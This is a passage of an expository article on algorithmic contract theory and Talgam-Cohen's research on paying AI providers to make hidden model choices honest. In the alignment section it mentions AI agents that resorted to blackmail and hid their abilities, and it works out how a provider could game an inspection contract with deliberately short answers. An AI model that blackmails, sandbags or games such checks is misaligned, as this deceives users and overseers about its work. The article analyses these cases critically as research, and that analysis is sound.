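The hard cases rely on extreme payments. With 50 variables, the ideal contract pays about 9 × 10¹⁵ with a probability of about one in 10¹⁵. No real principal could promise that, so the theorem doesn't establish how hard the problem is when payments have a realistic cap.

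Relaxing incentives slightly, with δ = 1/400, still leaves it NP-hard to guarantee more than 65% of the best IC payoff. But for every constant δ, some linear δ-IC contract earns the principal a constant fraction of the maximum welfare, however many actions and products there are. Under exact incentives, linear contracts can lose a factor of n because the welfare may build up over n separate steps. If the agent will give up δ, the principal can merge actions whose switching percentages lie within a factor of 1 + δ of each other, and the number of remaining steps depends only on δ.

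The constant is small, though. At δ = 0.1, the formula guarantees about 6% of the maximum welfare. The guaranteed payoff is always less than δ, so the agent may have to give up more than the principal is sure to gain.

### Would a rational agent forgo δ?

By definition, an agent that maximizes its utility takes any gain, however small. Dütting and colleagues defended δ-IC by citing evidence that workers "gift" effort to their employers, and Carroll's argument that people may follow a recommended action because working out a better one is difficult or deviating is unpleasant.

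This is plausible for a freelancer and a small δ, but less convincing for software. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen suggested in their 2024 survey of the field that programmed AI agents may show a "hyper-rationality" that is harder to attribute to people.

The appendix to *The Complexity of Contracts* has a more solid answer, which is to pay for exact incentives. The principal scales every payment down by a factor of 1 − √δ and adds a fraction √δ of the reward. The added commission brings the agent's interests closer to the principal's. The agent may still choose a different action, but only one that also leaves the principal with a good payoff. If the δ-IC contract promised the principal a payoff of P, the new contract is IC and earns at least

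(1 − √δ)P − (√δ − δ).

For example, with P = 0.5, the principal still gets at least 0.36 when δ = 0.01 and at least 0.485 when δ = 0.0001.

Some such loss is unavoidable. The appendix gives cases, for arbitrarily small δ, in which a δ-IC contract earns the principal a third more than the best IC contract. The principal's whole payoff in those cases is only about δ, so the extra third is tiny in absolute terms.

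When there are only a few actions, this conversion largely solves the problem. The principal can choose a very small δ, compute the contract and then restore exact incentives while losing little of the payoff, unless the payoff was tiny to begin with. The conversion doesn't help with the linear contract for many actions, because that contract's guaranteed payoff is below δ, and the formula gives a negative number for any P below δ. The linear contract result therefore depends on an agent who will accept less than the best payoff available.

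### When the principal can only draw samples

These algorithms assume the probabilities are known. Dütting and colleagues also considered a principal who can learn them only by trying out each action and recording what happens. They showed that this can require a very large number of trials, even with two actions and two products.

Suppose each of two products sells once in 10,000 trials without effort. With effort, one sells about 2.4 times in 10,000 and the other about 0.4 times, but the principal does not know which. The optimal contract pays only for sales of the product that sells more with effort. The principal can't tell the products apart until it has seen a sale under effort, so it needs thousands of trials to get within a factor of 1.15 of the optimum. In general, the number of trials needed grows like 1/√η, where η is the smallest nonzero probability of any outcome. Such rare outcomes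 matter because an optimal contract may put all of its payment on one of them, whereas a principal learning an average could ignore them.

They also proved that when no outcome is too rare, the principal can find a contract that is 4ε-IC and earns at most 5ε less than the optimal IC contract, using a number of trials per action roughly proportional to 1/(ηε²). With 50 products whose sales are uncertain and independent, however, the rarest outcome has a probability of at most 2⁻⁵⁰, so the method needs too many trials to be practical.

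In 2023 Tonghan Wang, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues tried a more experimental method, training neural networks to design contracts. CORDIS reports that this approach produced approximately optimal contracts for large numbers of actions and outcomes.

### Private costs and several principals

Two papers from 2021 addressed difficulties that the ALGOCONTRACT proposal later listed. One of them, *Contracts with Private Cost per Unit-of-Effort* by Alon, Dütting and Talgam-Cohen, studies agents who differ in their private cost per unit of effort, called their type. The principal can offer a menu in which the agent reports a type and receives a recommended action and a list of payments. The paper determines which assignments of actions to types such a menu can implement. An assignment can be implemented exactly when no weighted combination of types and actions gives the same odds over outcomes at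 a lower total cost. This extends Hermalin and Katz's condition for a single agent.

If the principal could see the agent's action, she could use any assignment of actions to costs in which agents with higher costs never get more demanding work. With hidden actions, this condition is still necessary but no longer sufficient. The cost levels at which the recommended action changes determine the whole assignment, so with few actions and a finite list of possible costs, a computer can try every assignment that meets the condition and solve a linear program for each. This finds the optimal menu in polynomial time when the number of actions is constant. Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang had shown that if agents differ in their probabilities instead of their costs, there is a limit to how closely any fast algorithm can approximate the optimal menu, even with a constant number of actions, unless P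 equals NP.

The other paper concerns several principals who share an agent. Traditionally, each principal offers to pay its stated value for every outcome, which gives principals a reason to understate their values and let others pay. In *Incomplete Information VCG Contracts for Common Agency*, Alon, Lavi and colleagues (2021) showed that with n principals, welfare in a bad equilibrium can fall to around 1/n of the maximum. They instead adapted the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, in which each bidder's payment depends on the others' bids. They proved that contracts of this form are the only ones under which every principal does best to report truthfully and the agent maximizes welfare.

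These contracts cannot always combine limited liability with a guarantee that no principal loses by taking part, even when there is only one principal. Suppose the principal in the three-action example might place no value on the results. For truthful reporting to be its best choice, the agent's expected utility must be the same whatever the principal reports. A principal who places no value on the results will not pay anything, so that utility has to be zero. But when the rewards are 0, 1 and 7, inducing the welfare-maximizing action under limited liability gives the agent an expected utility of at least 0.5. Alon and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether a given setting allows both properties, and another that computes the payments when it does.

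### Turning algorithms into contracts

More recently, Talgam-Cohen has studied how much harder a familiar optimization problem becomes when someone else has to carry out the solution. The test case is the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of tasks that fits into a limited amount of time. Solving it exactly is NP-hard, but well-known algorithms quickly find solutions within 1%, or any other chosen margin, of the optimum.

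In the version that CORDIS calls "Knapsack Contracts", the principal delegates jobs one after another before a deadline, and each agent's effort affects how long a job takes. The principal must pay for effort even if the job finishes too late. *Pandora's Knapsack via Simple Policies* (Barak, Berlin and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to a scheduling problem without agents, in which each level of effort becomes one way of running a job.

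If jobs cost nothing to run, a fixed order chosen in advance comes within a constant factor of the best schedule that adapts to events. Barak and colleagues showed that a fixed order can do worse when jobs have costs, especially if they barely pay for themselves. If the least profitable job costs 100 times its net gain, a fixed order can lose a factor of order 100. If the principal can stop early, the loss falls to a factor of order 10. To get back to a constant factor, the principal must also be able to skip a job when too little time remains for it.

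In *An Algorithm-to-Contract Framework without Demand Queries*, Doron-Arad, Shachnai and colleagues (2025) studied a single agent who chooses a set of tasks within a time limit and receives a percentage of the reward. Algorithms for such problems can learn about the rewards through two kinds of query. A value query returns the expected reward of a given set of tasks. A demand query takes a price for each task and returns the set with the highest reward minus prices.

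Finding the optimal contract with value queries alone can take far too many of them. *When Contracts Get Complex* (2024) gives a family of reward functions for which the number is exponential, averaging more than 30 trillion for 50 tasks. *Combinatorial Contracts Through Demand Types* (2026) identifies some families for which a polynomial number is enough. Much of the earlier work assumed that demand queries were also available. With a time limit, however, answering a demand query means solving a knapsack problem, so this assumption leaves out the difficulty that Doron-Arad and colleagues wanted to measure.

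They proved that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm without demand queries can keep the agent's incentives exact while coming close to the principal's optimal payoff, or reach that optimum exactly with nearly exact incentives. But if both requirements are relaxed slightly, a fast algorithm can bring the agent within a factor of 1 − ε of its best possible utility and the principal within the same factor of the optimum. The algorithm finds sets of tasks that are good for both parties at a given percentage, then uses them to search for a good percentage. The same approach works with several time or money budgets and with tasks that must form a matching, such as pairing workers with shifts.

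Approximate incentives are easier to defend here than in the 2020 paper. The agent's choice is an NP-hard problem, so even an agent trying to maximize its utility may be unable to find the best option. The allowed shortfall from that option is also a fraction of the agent's utility instead of a fixed amount, so it shrinks when the agent has little to gain.

### Teams of agents

A principal who can hire a team must choose which agents to include. If a set S of agents works and produces an expected reward f(S), each member needs a share of the reward equal to its cost divided by the amount by which f(S) would fall without it. Suppose either of two agents alone produces 0.5, both together produce 0.8, and each has a cost of 0.1. One agent working alone needs a share of 1/5, which leaves the principal 0.4. If both work, each adds only 0.3 and needs a share of 1/3, so the principal keeps about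 0.27. The principal therefore hires one agent, although hiring both would raise welfare from 0.4 to 0.6. The main algorithms for choosing a team come from other researchers. In *Multi-Agent Contracts* (2022), Dütting, Ezra, Feldman and Kesselheim showed how to get within a constant factor of the principal's best payoff for broad classes of rewards, including those where extra agents add less and less. *Welfare and Beyond in Multi-Agent Contracts* (2025), by Aharoni, Hoefer and Talgam-Cohen, studies teams chosen to maximize welfare. It shows that for much the same classes, the principal's best payoff is at least a constant fraction of the highest welfare that any feasible division of the reward can achieve. An algorithm that does well for the principal therefore also does reasonably well for welfare in these classes, but the guarantee can fail badly when agents are productive only in combination.

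## Contracts for AI systems and her view of alignment

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, a fragment of text about four characters long. The customer sees the answer but not which model produced it. If a hospital pays the rate for a provider's best model to summarize medical notes, the provider can send some of the notes to a cheaper model and keep the difference. Answers vary from run to run, so one weak summary is little evidence of a switch. Such substitution is a form of moral hazard in which the hidden action is the choice of model rather than the level of effort. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) cite an audit by Cai and colleagues, who found substitution hard to detect from the answers alone and suggested remedies such as hardware that verifies which model ran. Talgam-Cohen and her co-authors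 instead look for a payment scheme that gives the provider no reason to switch.

### Payment as a statistical test

Talgam-Cohen and her coauthors studied contracts for trained models before contracts for text. In *Delegated Classification* (Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld, 2023), a hospital might pay a firm to build a classifier that decides which patients to admit. The firm secretly chooses how many training examples to pay for, and the hospital can only test the finished classifier on its own cases. If the hospital pays its whole budget whatever the result, the firm does as little as possible. Under two regularity conditions on how accuracy improves with data, the best use of a fixed budget is to pay all of it if accuracy reaches a threshold and nothing otherwise. When the firm has only two levels of effort to choose from, finding the best contract is equivalent to the classic statistical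 problem of telling two hypotheses apart with the fewest errors, which the Neyman–Pearson lemma solves.

*Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) extended this link to language models and to any number of actions. In the paper, a provider has several models, and an automatic evaluator scores each answer. The user knows from past data how often each model gets each score, but not what the models cost to run. The user knows only an upper bound b on how much more the strongest model costs per answer than the cheapest. A contract is cost-robust if the strongest model is the provider's best choice under any costs within that bound.

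To see where the statistics come in, suppose the user pays B when an answer passes some test and nothing when it fails. Let TP be the probability that the strongest model passes, and FP the probability that a cheaper one does. Using the strongest model raises the provider's expected pay by B(TP − FP), which has to cover the extra cost b. The smallest sufficient payment is therefore

B = b/(TP − FP).

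The strongest model fails with probability FN = 1 − TP, so the denominator equals 1 − (FP + FN). To minimize the maximum payment, a user should therefore choose the test with the smallest sum of error rates. The expected payment is B × TP = b/(1 − FP/TP), so a user who cares more about the average should choose the test with the smallest ratio FP/TP. If there are several cheaper models, FP is the pass rate of the one most likely to pass. Saig and colleagues proved that no cost-robust contract beats the ones these tests produce, provided that a test may also give partial credit.

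For instance, if the strong model's code passes 60% of the time, the cheap model's passes 40% of the time, and the strong model costs one cent more per answer, the user must pay 5 cents per pass, or 3 cents on average. If the pass rates are 90% and 80%, both models are better but harder to tell apart, so the user must pay 10 cents per pass, or 9 cents on average.

In experiments, Saig and colleagues computed contracts for three sizes of Code Llama, an open model for programming, on a set of 974 entry-level problems and a harder set of 164. The easier set required higher payments because the largest model outperformed the others by less on it. Payments were almost 15% higher on both sets when the running costs were unknown.

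They also computed contracts for three sizes of Llama 2 on a chat benchmark with 80 prompts, where GPT-4 scores answers from 1 to 10. Among contracts that never pay less for a higher score, the one with the lowest maximum payment pays nothing for the worst score, a base rate for the middle scores and a bonus for the best. Not knowing the costs raised the lowest possible average payment from $4.19 to $4.82 per million tokens. It raised the lowest maximum payment from $6.16 to $6.63, or about 8% (the paper prints 1.7%, which does not match its figures).

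The dollar amounts are rough because they come from the models' electricity use, and benchmark prompts are much narrower than real ones. I think a more important limitation is the assumption that the user knows the score distribution of every model the provider might use, since a provider may have models that no customer has heard of.

### Buying a second opinion only when it helps

The 2024 contracts also assume that evaluation is free. But a careful check can easily cost more than the answer, so in the 2026 paper the user first sees a crude signal for free and then decides whether to pay for a proper inspection. An adaptive contract specifies in advance which signals lead to an inspection and what the provider earns in each case.

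The main experiment uses three OpenAI models, now long superseded, and AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares each model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's. The free signal is whether the answer has at least 250 characters. An inspection costs $0.30, the benchmark's reported price for a human comparison, and Saig and colleagues assumed an answer preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's is worth $2 to the user.

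| | Short answers | Preferred, if short | Preferred, if long | Cost per answer | Average value to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21% | 22% | 5% | $0.00030 | $0.17 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 10% | 39% | 44% | $0.00028 | $0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 46% | 55% | $0.00468 | $1.08 |

Under the optimal contract, the user inspects short answers and pays $0.47 for those that win the comparison. The user pays $0.03 for long answers without inspecting them. The provider then profits most by using GPT-4o, and the user keeps $1.00 per answer on average, 14% more than under the best non-adaptive scheme.

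The table explains the 14%. A user who pays by length alone cannot get GPT-4o, because GPT-4o Mini writes long answers slightly more often and GPT-3.5 Turbo writes short ones much more often. That user ends up with GPT-4o Mini, worth about $0.88. A user who inspects every answer can get GPT-4o but spends $0.30 per answer on inspection. Under the adaptive contract, the user inspects only 11% of answers, which costs about 3 cents per answer on average, and the payments average about 5 cents.

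Those 5 cents are roughly eleven times what GPT-4o costs to run, so most of the payment is needed only because the provider's choice is hidden. The gain also depends on the assumed prices, though it stayed positive when Saig and colleagues raised or lowered the cost of inspection by up to a factor of five. When they resampled the prompts 100 times, the adaptive contract was strictly better in about 90% of cases, by 1.5% to 21%.

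A second study used SWE-Bench, a set of real software bugs, and six OpenAI models up to GPT-5. The user runs two tests and may then pay for eight more. When tests are cheap, the best policy is to run the extra tests after two passes. When they are more expensive, it is better to run them after two failures, and if the price is higher still, the user should never run them. Under GPT-5, two failures are rarer than two passes (about 12% of cases against 42%), so the user buys the extra tests less often.

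Finding the optimal adaptive contract is computationally easy if there are few models, or if the two evaluations are independent and the user wants the costliest model. In general, even approximating the optimum within a constant factor is NP-hard.

When inspection is random, no contract is optimal. The user can always inspect half as often and double the payment made after an inspection, which leaves the provider's incentives unchanged and halves the expected cost of inspection. Saig and colleagues restored an optimum with either of two restrictions: the user cannot commit to a probability of inspecting, or an inspection can only lower the payment. In one of their examples, the user's total cost is 6.6 when inspection is certain, about 6.3 when it is random under the first restriction, and about 6.4 under the second.

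### Agents that learn by trial and error

An AI system may learn how to respond to a contract from experience instead of calculating its best response. Guru Guruganesh, Yoav Kolumbus, Jon Schneider, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues studied this in *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (2024), where the two parties deal repeatedly and the agent favours whatever would have worked best so far. For projects that succeed or fail, they found that the principal's best plan against a common class of learning algorithms is to pay a fixed percentage for a while and then nothing. After the pay stops, the agent's past experience still favours effort, so it moves to cheaper actions only gradually. In the three-action example, a principal who pays half the reward for 100 rounds earns 3 per round. If it then pays nothing for another 100 rounds, the agent takes action 2 throughout and the principal earns 4 per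 round, for an average of 3.5. The agent ends up with nothing overall, although in other cases both sides do better than under the best fixed contract.

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, studied the pricing question independently. Their agent chooses a model and how many tokens to use, and receives a percentage of the value of the result. Extra tokens help less and less as accuracy approaches the model's ceiling. If a model is worth running only when the agent's share exceeds τ, the best share for the principal to offer for that model is √τ. With τ = 4%, for example, the principal offers 20% and the agent reaches 80% of the ceiling. The best share can differ when the agent has several models, because the principal may have to pay more to make it switch to a better one. In simulations based on open models, a principal and an agent who both learned by trial and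 error ended up close to these predictions. The simulated agent, however, was an algorithm built to maximize its income. The simulations did not test whether a language model would respond to pay in the same way, and much of Talgam-Cohen's argument about alignment depends on that.

### Misalignment as moral hazard

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In *Teaming Up with AI*, a chapter supported by Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) argue that misaligned AI resembles an employee who cuts corners. An AI agent can fail its user because the user did not fully communicate the goal, or because the agent has picked up conflicting goals from elsewhere. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen propose modelling an AI agent as if it maximized the user's payment minus the cost of the work. If that is right, current pricing encourages the wrong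 behaviour, because paying by the token rewards wordiness and a flat subscription rewards skimping on quality. Their remedy is outcome-based pricing, under which the user pays for the measured quality of the result.

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen acknowledge that their model rests partly on "conflating AI agents with their providers". It is quite convincing for providers, who receive the money, bear the computing cost and choose the AI model. The contracts in the two pricing papers require only this, so they would work even if the AI model had no goals.

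The argument is weaker for agents than for providers. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen suggest that agents may share their provider's trade-off by design or learn it in training. But their examples of misalignment include agents that resorted to blackmail and agents that hid their abilities to avoid serving a user's goal. Neither behavior obviously saves computing costs, and it is hard to see what payment to the provider would have prevented either one. Outcome-based pricing could still help indirectly by giving providers a stronger reason to train agents that serve users well, but only to the extent that providers know how to do so.

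They also concede that agents' responsiveness to incentives is "less clear" than that of human workers and depends on training. As evidence that agents can respond, they cite work by John Horton and colleagues, who used language models to simulate people in economic experiments. But a model can simulate a person who wants money without being motivated by money itself. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen expect the rational model to fit better as AI improves, but greater rationality would only make an agent better at pursuing whatever goals it has. They also note that developers can program or train an agent's objective. There is little need to pay the agent if this succeeds, and nobody can be sure that payment would influence it if this fails.

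Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen's main real-world evidence is a drop in the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, on complex engineering tasks. Boris Cherny, who created the tool, attributed the drop to two design changes. One let the model determine how long to think, and the other set its default effort to medium. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen interpret this as a gain in profit at users' expense. But people at Anthropic made these changes, so the episode is evidence about a provider, not about an AI agent's preferences. The changes were also meant to make the tool faster, which many users value. Their effect on profit depends on how customers pay, since those who pay by the token pay less when the model thinks less.

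Moral hazard usually leaves the agent a surplus, which economists call an agency rent, so it matters who the agent is. The forum essay *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* treats the size of these rents as crucial to how much influence AI systems could gain, and argues that the rents tend to grow with task complexity. In the AlpacaEval experiment, the rent is about 4.6 cents per answer. For now a company would receive this money, but an AI agent that really did maximize its own income would accumulate it.

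Outcome-based pricing also depends on market conditions. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen think that providers may keep charging for computing if they compete mainly on performance, and that in a market with a few dominant providers, only large customers might be able to negotiate better terms. They also see signs of wider adoption of outcome-based pricing. For example, in its 2026 guidance for business customers, Amazon suggests paying a recruitment agent a set amount for each successful candidate it screens and another for each hire.

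### What a contract leaves out

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield drew on the same branch of economics but stressed its limits. Nobody can write a contract that covers every situation. Human contracts work anyway because law, custom and common sense fill the gaps. A worker paid only for each box carried across a room will still walk around a vase in the way, while a robot with the same incentive may knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore proposed research on AI that can fill such gaps as people do.

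Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen cite this work and accept that AI agents lack built-in common sense. Paying for results partly addresses this, since the user does not have to describe how to do the task. But the user must still define a good result, and can just as easily leave the vase out of that definition.

The other objection goes back to Holmström and Paul Milgrom in 1991. They showed that when a job has several parts and only some are easy to measure, strong rewards for the measurable parts draw effort away from the rest. If schools pay teachers by test scores, for instance, teachers may neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking. In such cases a fixed wage can work better than a bonus, and it can also help to give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people.

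The AlpacaEval contract would be open to this kind of gaming. A provider that honestly uses GPT-4o earns about 4.6 cents per answer after costs. It would earn more by using GPT-4o Mini and limiting every answer to under 250 characters, as long as about one answer in ten won its comparison, and the user would have to pay for an inspection every time. The contract model excludes this strategy by assuming that the provider can only choose among three language models whose answers have fixed lengths.

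A contract that pays the agent a percentage of the user's whole reward would be harder to game, and such contracts have robustness guarantees that extend to agents with several tasks. But the user of a medical summary cannot easily put a figure on its whole value. Better evaluation narrows the gap between what the user measures and what the user wants, so it is worth studying how to make evaluation cheaper. Some gap remains, though, and a more capable agent may be better at finding it.

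### The Alignment Project and the 2026 workshop

Some funders of alignment research want more work of this kind. The UK AI Security Institute's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of the research agenda for its Alignment Project, calls for incentives that steer strategic AI agents towards good outcomes. Talgam-Cohen dates her grant from this fund to 2026, and her CV lists it as "Mitigating Moral Hazard in AI Using Contracts". The Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first awards, chosen from more than 800 applications, and an increase in the fund's total to £27 million. It profiles only three projects, not including hers, so the details of her award come from her website and CV. In one of the three, Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues also apply economics to alignment, studying how rules and information could help people control AI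 systems. The fund's backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, which all sell the kind of service whose pricing she wants to change.

Talgam-Cohen also organized a workshop on incentive-based AI alignment with Immorlica, Saig and the economist Alex Smolin, held on 6 July 2026 at the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation. It included invited talks, short presentations and posters. The organizers looked beyond contracts, asking where misaligned incentives come from, how markets might fail when AI systems are misaligned, and which economic tools could help, including auctions and other mechanisms, monitoring, bargaining and debate between AI systems. They also invited work on estimating what AI systems value, which would help test whether payment minus cost describes these values well.
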